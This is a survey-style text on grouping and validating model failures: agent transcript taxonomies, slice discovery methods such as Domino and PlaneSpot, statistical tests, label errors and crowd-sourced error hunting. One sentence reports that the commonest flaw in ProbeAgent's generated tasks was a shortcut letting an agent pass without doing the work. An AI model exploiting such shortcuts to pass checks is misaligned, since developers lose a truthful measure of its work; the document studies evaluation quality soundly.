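An agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it act over many steps, for instance by editing files or searching the web. A transcript records each action and its result. Grouping failed transcripts is harder than grouping wrong answers because the cause may not be clear from the final outcome. A missing report could mean that the agent couldn't do the calculation, or that it did the calculation but never saved the file.

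Some researchers sort these failures into fixed categories. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses ten, such as stopping too early or repeating a step, and arranges them by whether the failure appears in the agent's reasoning, its control of the process or its actions. Others derive the categories from the data. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a language model describes each failed conversation between agents without seeing a list of possible causes, and k-means clusters the descriptions into 16 groups. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026), a language model reads each failed run and either assigns it to an existing group, renaming the group if necessary, or starts a new one. This method doesn't need embeddings, but the groups may depend on the order in which the model reads the runs.

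The mix of failures also depends on where the transcripts come from. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares failures in research papers with failures that people reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The share of failures in carrying out actions was 48 percentage points higher in the GitHub reports. Many of the reported problems came from outside tools, so a developer couldn't have fixed them by improving the agent.

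*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which extends ProbeLLM to agents, is the most thorough test of such groups. The program builds new tasks from existing ones, runs an agent on them, and has a language model explain each failure. Before running the agent, it checks that a reference solution passes each task and that doing nothing fails it, then has a language model review the task. Of 1,451 attempted tasks, the first check rejected 349 and the review another 638. The most common fault was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the work.

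ProbeAgent groups failures by embedding descriptions of their causes and linking similar ones. But linking alone can put unrelated failures A and C in the same group because both are similar to B. The program therefore requires the average similarity within a group to exceed the similarity between any member and any failure outside it. In a test on 961 failures, removing this rule merged 505 groups into 23, one of which contained 650 failures.

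The resulting groups are much more specific than fixed categories. The 264 failures that one fixed scheme classed as "incomplete" fell into 163 of ProbeAgent's groups, which separated agents that planned without acting from those that did the work but didn't deliver it. In a small check, two people accepted 90% of the descriptions assigned to failures and rejected 83% of similar but incorrect ones. However, the full set of 1,244 failures, from 22 combinations of model and software, formed 565 groups, or about two failures per group. A developer would still have hundreds of descriptions to read.

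An explanation based on one transcript is only a guess about how the agent usually behaves. To test it, ProbeAgent builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the setting. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet but didn't save its report, a sibling task might require it to query a database and save the result. The explanation passes if the same error recurs in at least two-thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three.

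Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations this way, and 94 had enough siblings to judge. Only 20 of those passed. The error never recurred for 48 and recurred too rarely for 26. Some siblings may have lost whatever caused the error, but most of the explanations described something the agent didn't do regularly. *TRUE* (2026) uses a related test for reasoning problems. It adds a suspected cause of failure to problems the model solved and removes it from problems the model got wrong, so a developer can see whether each change affects the result.

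## Checking whether a cluster describes a real weakness

A method that searches for errors will find some even where the model does well. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of photographs of "zebras with people". If a method returns only the other 10%, every photograph the developer sees will fit that description and be misclassified, so the developer may wrongly conclude that the model always fails on such photographs.

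The error rate inside a cluster is a poor guide to the error rate on the kind of input the cluster seems to represent, so each slice hypothesis needs a validation sample.

### How often people guess right

Johnson and colleagues measured how often people form correct slice hypotheses from clusters. They trained a small image model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and looked at five kinds of object, namely aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot (both error-aware clustering methods) and four made of randomly chosen errors, 60 slices in all. Fifteen computer science students each saw the top 20 images from each of 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they described a group on which they thought the model did worse. Three students saw each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

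The researchers then searched for photographs that matched each description and labelled up to 40 of them by hand, without seeing whether the model had got them right. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a comparison sample of the same object. They were able to check the 136 hypotheses for which they found at least 15 photographs each, and 51% of those were correct.

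| Source of the slices | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's improvement over random errors was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0007, compared with 0.38 for PlaneSpot). Even with Domino, about one hypothesis in four was wrong.

A slice's coherence didn't predict whether its description was correct. Among descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices, 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. PlaneSpot's slices were about as coherent as Domino's but led to fewer correct hypotheses. This fits the zebra example, since a cluster can show a clear concept and still leave out the images of it that the model classified correctly.

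The students often described the same images differently. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 Domino and PlaneSpot slices, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. A developer who asks only one person to describe a cluster may therefore miss the correct description.

The percentages are rough. With only 15 photographs, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 12 points, so some hypotheses must have fallen on the wrong side of the 20-point threshold by chance. The significance test treated all the hypotheses as independent, although up to three came from the same slice. The validation photographs came from the same test set that the algorithms had searched, so they could include some of the errors that led to the hypothesis. The 44 hypotheses the researchers couldn't check may have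 described unusually rare groups, which are often the ones developers most need to know about.

It is also unclear how far the results apply elsewhere. The participants were students with some knowledge of machine learning, and radiologists looking at X-rays might do better or worse. The instructions asked for a single concept per slice, though people in a pilot study had often wanted to name two. No later study seems to have repeated the experiment. When Chen and colleagues tested HiBug2, they asked four practitioners whether they preferred it or the original HiBug, but didn't check whether the slices found were real.

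Automatic descriptions have been less reliable. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 captions from each of two versions of Domino. About 62% of one version's captions and 33% of the other's were nonsensical or left out the object. For each remaining caption, the researchers found 50 new photographs that matched it. A strong image classifier, ViT-H/14, failed on 8.6% of the photographs for one version and 7.3% for the other, both lower than its 11.5% failure rate on ordinary test images. One caption, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", was clear, but the classifier failed on only 10% of matching photographs.

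The captions look better when compared with photographs that the researchers found by searching for the object alone. The classifier failed on only 1.3% of those photographs. It failed more often on the captioned groups, so some of the captions may have captured a mild weakness.

### Testing one hypothesis

The first step is to write the hypothesis precisely enough that another person could decide whether a new input fits it. In their instructions, Johnson and colleagues advised against "small tennis rackets", because people may disagree about what counts as small, and suggested "tennis rackets designed for children". For the hypothesis "people feeding a giraffe", they required a visible person, and food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. It's best to settle such rules before looking at the model's answers, because otherwise it is tempting to accept a doubtful photograph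 when the model got it wrong and reject it when the model got it right.

The next step is to collect the validation sample. The simplest way is to set aside part of the evaluation data before the search begins, although this leaves fewer examples for clustering. The sample has to include matching inputs that the model got right as well as those it got wrong.

Suppose a model has a 5% error rate overall, and 14 of the top 20 items in a cluster are errors. Most of them show bicycles behind railings. The developer collects 80 new photographs of bicycles behind railings, and the model gets nine wrong. That 11% error rate is far below the cluster's 70% but still about twice the model's overall rate.

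The developer can run a binomial test, as EvalTree does, to see whether chance could explain the difference. The probability that a group with the ordinary error rate would produce nine or more errors in 80 is about 0.02. This is a one-sided *p*-value, because it counts only results at least as bad as the one observed. The same calculation on the original 14 errors out of 20 gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, but that figure is meaningless because the algorithm selected those images partly because the model got them wrong.

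The test treats the 5% error rate as exactly known, which is reasonable if that rate was measured on thousands of items. When both error rates come from small samples, Fisher's exact test allows for the uncertainty in each. Yang and colleagues used it to check the slices that SemSlicer tagged.

### Looking for counterexamples

A hypothesis can pass this test and still name the wrong feature. If the model does badly on all zebras, it will do badly on "zebras with people", and a developer who tests only that group may wrongly conclude that the people cause the errors. Testing zebras without people would reveal the mistake. In the bicycle example, the developer could compare bicycles behind railings with bicycles in the open and bicycles partly hidden by something else, such as a parked car.

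It also helps to look for inputs that fit a cluster's description but differ from the ones in the cluster. In the user study in *VLSlice* (2023), many participants with a simple search tool named a slice "formal wear" when it contained only masculine-looking people in suits. One participant with a more flexible tool started with a similar slice, explored further and renamed it "men in suits". He then searched separately for women's formal clothes.

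Johnson and colleagues suggest that software should show people examples that contradict their hypothesis, because most existing tools look for examples similar to those that support it. Several of their participants wanted to look up more images to test their descriptions. *VISLIX* (2025) describes a later tool that lets users define a slice of the data in words and measures how well the model does on it.

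If the developer changes the description because of the counterexamples, the revised description is a new hypothesis. It needs a new validation sample, since the developer drew on the old one to write it.

### Testing many hypotheses

If the bicycle hypothesis were the only one tested, a *p*-value of 0.02 would be below the usual threshold of 0.05. But a search normally produces many hypotheses, and testing them all at that threshold is likely to lead to false alarms, as with Slice Finder.

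The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For ten hypotheses, the threshold becomes 0.005, so nine errors in 80 are no longer enough and the model would have to make at least 11. The number of tests has to include hypotheses that the developer tested and then dropped. If three people describe the same cluster in different ways, each description counts as a separate test.

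The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It aims to limit the average share of false findings among those a developer accepts, rather than the chance of any false finding. The developer sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and, with ten tests, compares them in order with 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on. The developer then finds the last *p*-value that meets its limit and accepts that hypothesis and all those before it. If three of the other hypotheses had smaller *p*-values, the bicycle hypothesis would be fourth, with a limit of 0.020, and would pass. This correction makes sense when a false alarm leads only to some extra investigation. Bonferroni is safer when each accepted hypothesis leads to something expensive, such as collecting data in another country.

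In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) show how much a search can exaggerate a pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered 56 of their 115 questions about documents. They searched for patterns in about half of the questions and kept the rest for checking. In the search half, 20 of 34 properties had a gap in error rates of at least 10 points. The gap for one property, a high density of phrases that name things, was 36 points, with a *p*-value of 0.008. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the *p*-value rose to 0.28, and in the other half of the questions the gap was only 5 points. SliceLine, run on the same model's answers, returned groups with error rates of 85% to 93% that a developer might easily have taken for real weaknesses.

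A real weakness can also look larger in the search data than it is. In another test, Claude had to find codes in linked tables, with some questions needing one lookup and others three. The error rate on three-lookup questions was 67 percentage points higher in the search half and 48 points higher in the checking half. The weakness was clearly real, but a developer should report the 48-point difference.

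Repantis and colleagues also propose their own screening method, which compares each gap with the gaps that appear after randomly shuffling which questions have a property. To measure false alarms, they shuffled the model's errors so that no real pattern remained. Their method, with the check on the second half, still reported at least one pattern in up to 8.5% of trials. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction, with the same check, did so in at most 1.6%, so it seems the better choice, at least with small samples.

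### When a real weakness fails the test

Strict thresholds make it easier to miss real weaknesses. With 80 photographs and a threshold of 0.005, a group with a true error rate of 10%, twice the average, would pass only 17% of the time, compared with 94% for a group with a true error rate of 20%. Repantis and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of their own method. With about 80 questions in each half, the method confirmed a true gap of 15 points in less than 10% of trials, and the gap had to be about 36 points for the method to succeed in 80% of trials.

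The bicycle result is therefore inconclusive. Nine errors in 80 are compatible with a true error rate of about 6% to 20%, so the weakness could be trivial or serious. If bicycles behind railings matter for safety, the developer should take a larger sample. If the model made 18 errors on 160 new photographs, the same error rate as before, the *p*-value would be about 0.001, low enough to pass.

The developer should choose the size of the new sample in advance and test that sample separately. Adding photographs to the original 80 until the result passes would raise the chance of a false alarm, because each repeated test could produce a low *p*-value by chance.

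### Samples that are too easy or too hard

Finding matching inputs at random takes a lot of work. If 2% of photographs show the right scene, a person has to look through about 4,000 to find 80. Developers therefore often use a search program, but the photographs it finds may be easier or harder for the model than usual.

Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank the images against each description and found that it often favoured clear, typical views. Their model recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. A developer who compared such an easy sample with the whole collection could miss a group's real weakness. For skis, the top-ranked photographs were harder, with 62% accuracy compared with 74% overall.

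To reduce this problem, the researchers used CLIP to find both the validation sample and the comparison sample, and 51% of the hypotheses were correct. When they compared the same validation samples with all photographs of the object instead, the share fell to 37%. It rose to 68% when they kept that comparison but ranked images by how much better they fitted the hypothesis than the object's name alone. Domino did best and random errors did worst in all three versions, so the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the percentages.

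Another option is to have a model tag every input, which captures the target model's correct answers as well as its errors, but some tags will be wrong. SemSlicer's one false alarm was a slice of comments about gay people in a hate-speech test. The target model's accuracy was 64% on the comments SemSlicer tagged, below its overall accuracy of 69%, but 71% on the comments that actually belonged in the slice.

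Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, give a formula that corrects for wrong tags:

true error rate = (*b* × *e*₁ − (1 − *a*) × *e*₀) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

Here *e*₁ is the error rate on inputs with the tag and *e*₀ is the error rate on those without it. A person checks a sample from each group to estimate *a*, the share of tagged inputs that belong in the slice, and *b*, the share of untagged inputs that don't belong in it. In the earlier example of photographs with snow, wrong tags lowered the measured error rate from 60% to 32%. With *a* = 0.505, *b* = 1, *e*₁ = 0.322 and *e*₀ = 0.039, the formula gives the original 60%.

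The correction assumes that the tagger's mistakes are unrelated to the target model's, which isn't always true. Gannamaneni and colleagues tested it on a classifier that often failed to recognise people wearing hats. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%. The estimate from CLIP's tags was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For beardless people in hats, the true rate was 51%, and the correction overshot, raising the estimate from 33% to 69%.

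The formula also becomes unstable when *a* + *b* is close to 1, which means that the tags carry almost no information. Gannamaneni and colleagues discard slices where this happens, including the one that ranked first before the correction, people in hats with pale skin. The weakness on people in hats was real, but CLIP is poor at recognising pale skin, so there was no good reason to think skin colour contributed to it.

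### Wrong labels that look like weaknesses

New inputs don't protect a developer from wrong labels if the labels come from the same source as before. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (Hazy Research, 2022) reported that several of a classifier's errors were photographs of cars mislabeled as not cars. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt et al., 2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten popular test sets. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 items would have 330 wrong labels. If a model answered all 330 of those items correctly but had 500 apparent errors in total, about two-thirds of the apparent errors would be correct answers. A search for errors would tend to collect these mislabeled items, especially if the annotators had repeatedly made the same mistake on one kind of input.

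*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that faulty benchmark items caused as many as 93% of language models' apparent errors in one case and none in others. The program that marks the answers can also be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) therefore sorts apparent failures into model errors, benchmark errors and grader errors, such as when a marking program rejects a correct formula because it is written in a different form. A cluster of questions with long formulas as answers might reveal a weakness in the marking program rather than in the model.

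The best protection against wrong labels is to have someone relabel the validation sample without seeing the model's answers. If three of the nine errors in the bicycle example came from wrong labels, six errors in 80 would remain, and the *p*-value would rise to about 0.21. The person should also check the apparent successes, because wrong labels may be hiding errors among them. The ordinary inputs need checking too, since wrong labels probably account for part of their 5% error rate.

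Relabelling sometimes can't show whether a cluster describes a real weakness. The classifier that had trouble with hats often labelled photographs of people wearing them "artifact", a category for man-made objects. In the label system it had learned, the correct label for a photograph of a person could name an object or a hairstyle instead of the person, so whether "artifact" is a mistake depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

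## How many known weaknesses the clustering methods find

Researchers can use a validation sample to show that a reported weakness is false, but not to find weaknesses that the search missed. To count those, they need a complete list of the target model's error slices. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary model, because there are far too many possible slices to check one by one. Researchers therefore give a model weaknesses on purpose, run a slice discovery method on it, and count how many of the planted slices the method finds.

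### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a large set of these tests when they developed Domino. They started with data whose labels already record subclasses or attributes, such as celebrity photographs tagged for glasses and hair colour. They then changed the data to produce one of three kinds of error slice:

- For a rare slice, they cut a subclass down to between 1% and 10% of its class.
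- For a correlated slice, they selected examples so that some attribute had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with the right answer. The slice consists of the examples that break the pattern, such as collapsed lungs without drains.
- For a noisy-label slice, they gave the wrong label to between 1% and 30% of a subclass.

They trained a model on each data set and kept the setting if the model's accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the slice than elsewhere. This left 1,235 settings, of which 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. Of the total, 706 involved correlated slices, 327 noisy labels and 202 rare slices.

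Domino identified 36% of the slices, and earlier methods identified 23% at most. Even this scoring was generous. It compared each true slice with the returned slice that fitted it best, but a developer who doesn't know the true slices can't tell which returned slice that is. It also ignored how much of the true slice the method had found. Plumb and colleagues point to a case where the true slice was people wearing glasses but Domino returned men wearing glasses. A developer might have concluded that the model was biased against men.

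A trained model may have weaknesses that nobody planted, and the scoring unfairly gave methods no credit for finding them. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added 1,603 settings with simulated models, in which a program generates the predictions. For photographs, the simulated model was right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% of the time outside it, with the outside errors scattered at random. Methods usually scored higher on simulated models, partly because these had no other weaknesses to find and partly because the gap in accuracy was often larger.

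In tests on simulated models, Domino's scores also depended on the embeddings it used. On photographs, its average precision-at-10 was 0.57 with CLIP, about 0.48 with a network trained on images alone, and about 0.34 with an untrained network. The untrained network still reached more than half of CLIP's score, presumably because Domino also clusters by labels and predictions. Embeddings trained on paired text helped with medical data too, raising the score from 0.70 to 0.77 on X-rays and from 0.53 to 0.70 on brain recordings. On photographs with trained rather than simulated models, CLIP did no better than the image-only network, but both beat the target model's own embeddings by nearly 15 points.

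Eyuboglu and colleagues then gave several clustering algorithms the same embeddings. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino scored 0.64, about twice as high as GEORGE, the next best. On correlated slices, Domino scored lower than a baseline that sorts the examples into the four cells of a confusion matrix without any clustering. For a medical test, those cells are detected cases, missed cases, false alarms and correct all-clears.

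Suppose a test set has 100 cases of collapsed lung, 80 with drains and 20 without. If the model misses 4 of the 80 and 12 of the 20, ten missed cases picked at random will include 7.5 without drains on average, so the plain list of misses has a precision-at-10 of about 0.75. A person still has to notice that these cases lack drains, but the same is true with a cluster. Looking through the misses and the false alarms separately takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to do it before running anything more elaborate.

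### SpotCheck

Plumb and colleagues generated their own images so that they would know every weakness in a model. Their program, SpotCheck, makes pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text that vary in colour, size, texture and background. The target model classifies each picture by whether it contains a square. The researchers plant a weakness in a slice of the images by mislabelling every training image that fits the slice's definition, such as blue striped squares with text on a speckled background. The resulting models were about 99% accurate outside the planted slices and almost always wrong inside them, which leaves little room for other weaknesses.

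The scoring starts with the precision of a returned slice *R* for a true slice *T*:

precision = number of inputs in both *R* and *T* / number of inputs in *R*

If the precision reaches a threshold, *R* belongs to *T*. The true slice counts as found if the returned slices that belong to it together contain a large enough share of its members. Then

discovery rate = true slices found / all true slices

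false discovery rate = returned slices that belong to no true slice / all returned slices

Suppose a model has two error slices, 100 photographs of zebras and 50 of elephants with people. A method returns three groups. The first has 50 photographs, including 45 of zebras without people, the second has 45, including 40 of zebras with people, and the third has 40, including 10 of elephants with people. Suppose the thresholds for precision and coverage are both 0.8. The two zebra groups have precisions of 0.90 and 0.89 and together cover 85 of the 100 zebras, so the method has found that slice. The elephant group has a precision of 0.25, which is below the threshold. The discovery rate is 1/2 because the method found one of the two slices, and the false discovery rate is 1/3 because one of the three groups was not precise enough.

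If the rules didn't allow combining groups, the zebras would count as missed, because each group covers less than half of them. As Zhang and colleagues note, returned slices often split or merge the true ones, so any measure of recall depends on the matching rule. Most papers therefore report precision-at-10 instead, although it doesn't measure how much of a slice a method found.

Plumb and colleagues tested four methods (Domino, Spotlight, Barlow and their own PlaneSpot) on 100 models with one to three planted slices each. Barlow splits images with a decision tree. They let each method return ten groups. They then planted slices such as "zebras" and "elephants with people" in models trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and kinds of bird in models trained on OpenImages, another collection.

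| Method | Synthetic images: discovery rate | Synthetic images: false discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate | OpenImages: discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The drop in performance from synthetic images to photographs is larger than it looks, because the researchers also used looser criteria for photographs. They set both thresholds at 0.8 for the synthetic images and 0.5 for COCO, and on OpenImages a method had to cover only 30% of a slice. Even with the lower thresholds, the best method missed more than half of the slices in COCO.

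The low false discovery rates leave out some failures. Plumb and colleagues counted false slices only as far down each method's ranking as they needed to calculate the discovery rate, and they excluded models where the method found nothing. In the zebra example, the useless elephant group wouldn't count if the method ranked it last. For photographs, they couldn't calculate a false discovery rate, because a group that matches no planted slice might be a natural weakness.

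PlaneSpot's lead also didn't carry over to Domino's benchmark. Yu and colleagues ran four methods on the 886 settings that are publicly available, all with trained models, and measured precision-at-10:

| Method | Correlated | Rare | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Spotlight | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Domino | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| MCSD | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

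Yu and colleagues developed MCSD, so in both comparisons the winning method was the researchers' own. The tests also use different criteria. Yu and colleagues looked at the members of a single returned slice, while SpotCheck requires a method to cover most of every planted slice. The two groups using Domino's benchmark disagree about which slices are hard. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that methods generally did worst on rare slices, but in the later test Domino and MCSD did worst on correlated ones. A developer choosing a method shouldn't put much weight on its rank in any one benchmark.

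### Why the methods miss slices

The causes of misses were more consistent than the rankings of the methods. All four methods in SpotCheck found a smaller share of the weaknesses when a model had three than when it had one, and their false discovery rates rose. Plumb and colleagues found that discovery rates generally fell in the same way on COCO, where Domino beat PlaneSpot when the model had one broad weakness but did worse when it had several. A benchmark that plants one weakness at a time can therefore favour the wrong method for a model that has many.

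Narrow slices were also harder to find for every method except Spotlight. Each feature in SpotCheck's images usually takes one of two values with equal probability, so a slice with five required features contains about 3% of the images, and one with seven contains less than 1%. On COCO, the first results didn't separate this effect from that of the number of planted slices, because models with several planted slices were less likely to learn the narrow ones. Both effects remained in further tests that varied only the number of slices or only their narrowness.

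Some slices depend on features that the embedding barely records. All the methods struggled when a slice depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. Domino and Barlow, which take their embeddings from outside the target model, were more sensitive to the choice of feature than the other two. When Plumb and colleagues gave Domino the target model's own embeddings, its discovery rate on the synthetic images rose from 0.64 to 0.80. Eyuboglu and colleagues had found the opposite on photographs, probably because CLIP learned from photographs on the web and is less suited to drawings of striped squares. A developer with unusual data should probably try both kinds of embedding.

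Even when an embedding separates two weaknesses, the clustering may combine them. Plumb and colleagues examined the slices that PlaneSpot had failed to find. On average, 57% of their images were in groups that mixed several true slices, and 42% were in groups diluted with images from outside any true slice. In eight of the ten cases where merging accounted for at least half of the missed images, the researchers could easily see the slices as separate patches on PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map, though the clustering algorithm had merged them.

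The last cause is harder for a developer to fix. Most methods have a setting that strongly affects the result, and its best value depends on the weaknesses the developer is trying to find. In tuning runs on 20 synthetic models, Spotlight's discovery rate was 0.88 with a minimum group size of 1% or 2% of the data, but 0.49 at 0.5% and 0.48 at 4%. PlaneSpot's was 0.95 with a small weight on the model's confidence and 0.57 with none. Plumb and colleagues could choose the best values because they knew which weaknesses the models had. Spotlight's two best settings had the same average but performed very differently on narrow and broad slices, so a single value may not suit all the weaknesses in one model. Running a method several times with different settings would help, but the developer would have more groups to inspect and more hypotheses to test.

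### A benchmark for text

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) extended these tests to models that classify text. Its benchmark, DEIM, covers nine data sets for tasks such as judging grammar and detecting toxic comments. The paper also introduced Edisa, a mixture model like Domino's. Edisa groups texts by their embeddings, the classifier's predicted probabilities, and the distance between those probabilities and the right answer.

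To create a known slice, the researchers pick a feature, such as negation, and collect sentences containing it that the model got wrong. They mix these with randomly chosen examples and check what share of the collected sentences the method puts into error slices. Edisa found 59% of them on average and Domino 54%, but results ranged from about 10% on one set of film reviews to over 95% on some sets of online comments.

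High recall means little by itself, because a method could get it by returning everything. Average precision was only 19% for both methods, which is puzzling because Hua and colleagues say they added as many random examples as target sentences. With that mixture, returning everything would give a precision of at least 50%. Either the mixture was different or the score measures something else. The two methods' overall F1 scores, 29% and 28%, are too close to show that one is better.

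In another part of the benchmark, which is easier to interpret, the researchers fitted each method on labelled data and then used its error slices to predict which new texts a model would get wrong. For models based on BERT, an older language network, 63% of the texts that Edisa picked out were errors, compared with 51% for Domino. Choosing the texts on which the model was least confident also gave 51%, and choosing at random gave 31%. On average across the data sets, Domino did worse than the confidence baseline for all three kinds of network tested, by margins of less than one point to nearly ten.

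DEIM assumes that one feature explains each slice, and Edisa works only on classifiers. Evidence for models that write free text comes from separate tests, such as Stringham and colleagues' attempt to recover known failure patterns in GPT-4o and other language models.

### Newer tests with several weaknesses

Researchers have tested some newer methods on more than one weakness at a time. The four data sets that Konforti and colleagues used to test CB-SLICE had two known error slices each. Besides the concept-bottleneck models that CB-SLICE needs, the researchers tested the other methods on ordinary neural networks, which are closer to what most developers have. The precision-at-10 scores were:

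| Data set | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Spotlight found almost nothing here, although it had found 79% of the slices in SpotCheck. Konforti and colleagues suggest this is because a high loss doesn't distinguish one kind of failure from another. Tuning may also have mattered. Plumb and colleagues had tuned Spotlight on models with known weaknesses, whereas Konforti and colleagues chose the number of slices by the silhouette score, which doesn't use the known answers.

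These scores are averages over two slices, so a score of 0.5 could mean that a method found one perfectly and missed the other completely. They also don't penalise a method for reporting false slices. Konforti and colleagues checked CB-SLICE's unmatched slices only by eye, because there was no list of natural weaknesses to compare them with.

MCSD finds one slice at a time. To find another, Yu and colleagues remove the first slice's images and run it again. On photographs of blond people, the second slice contained women in vintage-style pictures, but this was a single example, and they didn't measure how often the procedure works. The tests of GH-ESD and EvalTree included more weaknesses. GH-ESD's test had 21 known slices for object detection, and EvalTree's had ten weaknesses planted in a simulated language model. None of these tests varied the number of weaknesses while keeping everything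 else the same, so they don't show whether newer methods avoid the decline that Plumb and colleagues found.

### Planted and natural weaknesses

The main objection to these numbers is that planted weaknesses may be unlike real ones. Real data rarely has the wrong label on every example of some kind. A slice is also unusually easy for an algorithm to find when the model is almost always wrong inside it and almost always right outside it.

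Plumb and colleagues tested less extreme ways of creating weaknesses in slices, using 50 synthetic settings. When they flipped half of the labels in each slice, the model learned all the intended weaknesses in 36 settings, compared with only five when they flipped 30%. Leaving the slice out of the training data never worked, because the model still performed well on combinations missing from that data. This explains why they chose to flip every label, but it doesn't make the resulting weaknesses realistic.

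Their stronger reply is that the effects of the weaknesses' number and narrowness also appeared on photographs. However, they planted those weaknesses by mislabelling too, so the effects don't depend on artificial images but may still depend on artificial errors. Domino's benchmark is more realistic in this respect because it includes rare subclasses and misleading correlations, which occur in practice. DEIM goes further by using mistakes that trained models made on their own, although the researchers then combined them into an artificial mixture.

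Plumb and colleagues also looked for natural weaknesses by drawing two-dimensional maps for models trained in the usual way and checking whether weaknesses from earlier papers were visible. Most were, including blond men and neckties without people, but a reported weakness on tiger cats not shown in close-up was not. This was much easier than searching for unknown weaknesses, because the researchers knew what they were looking for. They also observed that many of the weaknesses formed tiny clusters, odd shapes or scattered outliers that a standard clustering algorithm would be unlikely to return. Others had no clear edge. For example, a model's confidence on baseball gloves fell gradually as the pictures moved away from baseball fields.

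In one case, the map led Plumb and colleagues to question an earlier finding. Other researchers had reported that a model relied on people's hands to recognise tench, a kind of fish. Plumb and colleagues collected new pictures and found that the model recognised 40 of 40 tench that people were holding, 39 of 40 in nets and 35 of 40 underwater. The real weakness may be underwater pictures, though a difference of five in 40 is weak evidence.

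Natural weaknesses are therefore probably harder to find than planted ones, and the published discovery rates are more likely to be too high than too low. Unplanted weaknesses lower the measured rates, because a method's score drops when it finds one of them instead of a planted one, but this can't explain the misses on simulated models.

Yu and colleagues also point out that researchers can plant a slice only if the data already has labels for it, so every benchmark consists of weaknesses that somebody thought to record. Better planting wouldn't solve this problem. The slices in Domino's benchmark are mostly things with ordinary names, which embeddings trained on captions may represent best. None of these discovery rates applies to weaknesses without names or labels, such as the faint pattern left by a scanner.

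## Asking a crowd to find inputs that defeat a classifier

Developers can also look for failures by crowd elicitation, which means asking many people to propose inputs that the model gets wrong. Most projects follow the same steps. A contributor reads what the model is supposed to do, submits an input and gives the correct label. The input may be the address of a web page, a photograph from an existing collection or a sentence the contributor has just written. The model classifies the input, often while the contributor watches. Other people then label it, and if their label differs from the model's, the contributor earns money or points.

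### Beat the Machine

Attenberg and colleagues tested classifiers that flag web pages containing hate speech or adult content, so that advertisers can keep their ads off such pages. Fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech, which makes missed pages hard to find by inspection. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and the classifier misses one. An inspector would have to check all 20,000 pages to find it, and would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

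In the first version of Beat the Machine, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, submitted addresses of web pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each error. Trusted judges, hired separately, decided what each page contained. Their decisions took from a few minutes to a few hours, so workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The researchers therefore started showing the classifier's answer immediately and awarding provisional points, which turned into money when the judges confirmed the error.

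Harmless pages the classifier flagged were also much easier to find than hateful pages it missed, so workers mostly submitted harmless ones. Some workers submitted random pages and insisted every time that the classifier was wrong. To address both problems, the researchers split the work into two tasks, one for each kind of error. In the task for missed hate speech, the program could immediately reject any page the classifier had clearly flagged, so workers no longer gained anything by disputing correct flags.

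The last change was to the payment. A flat bonus pays as much for an error on a borderline page as for an unknown unknown, where the classifier is confident and wrong. In the final version, the bonus rose with the size of the classifier's mistake. Attenberg and colleagues describe the rule in words, and a simple version of it would be

bonus = 50 cents × probability that the classifier gave to the wrong answer

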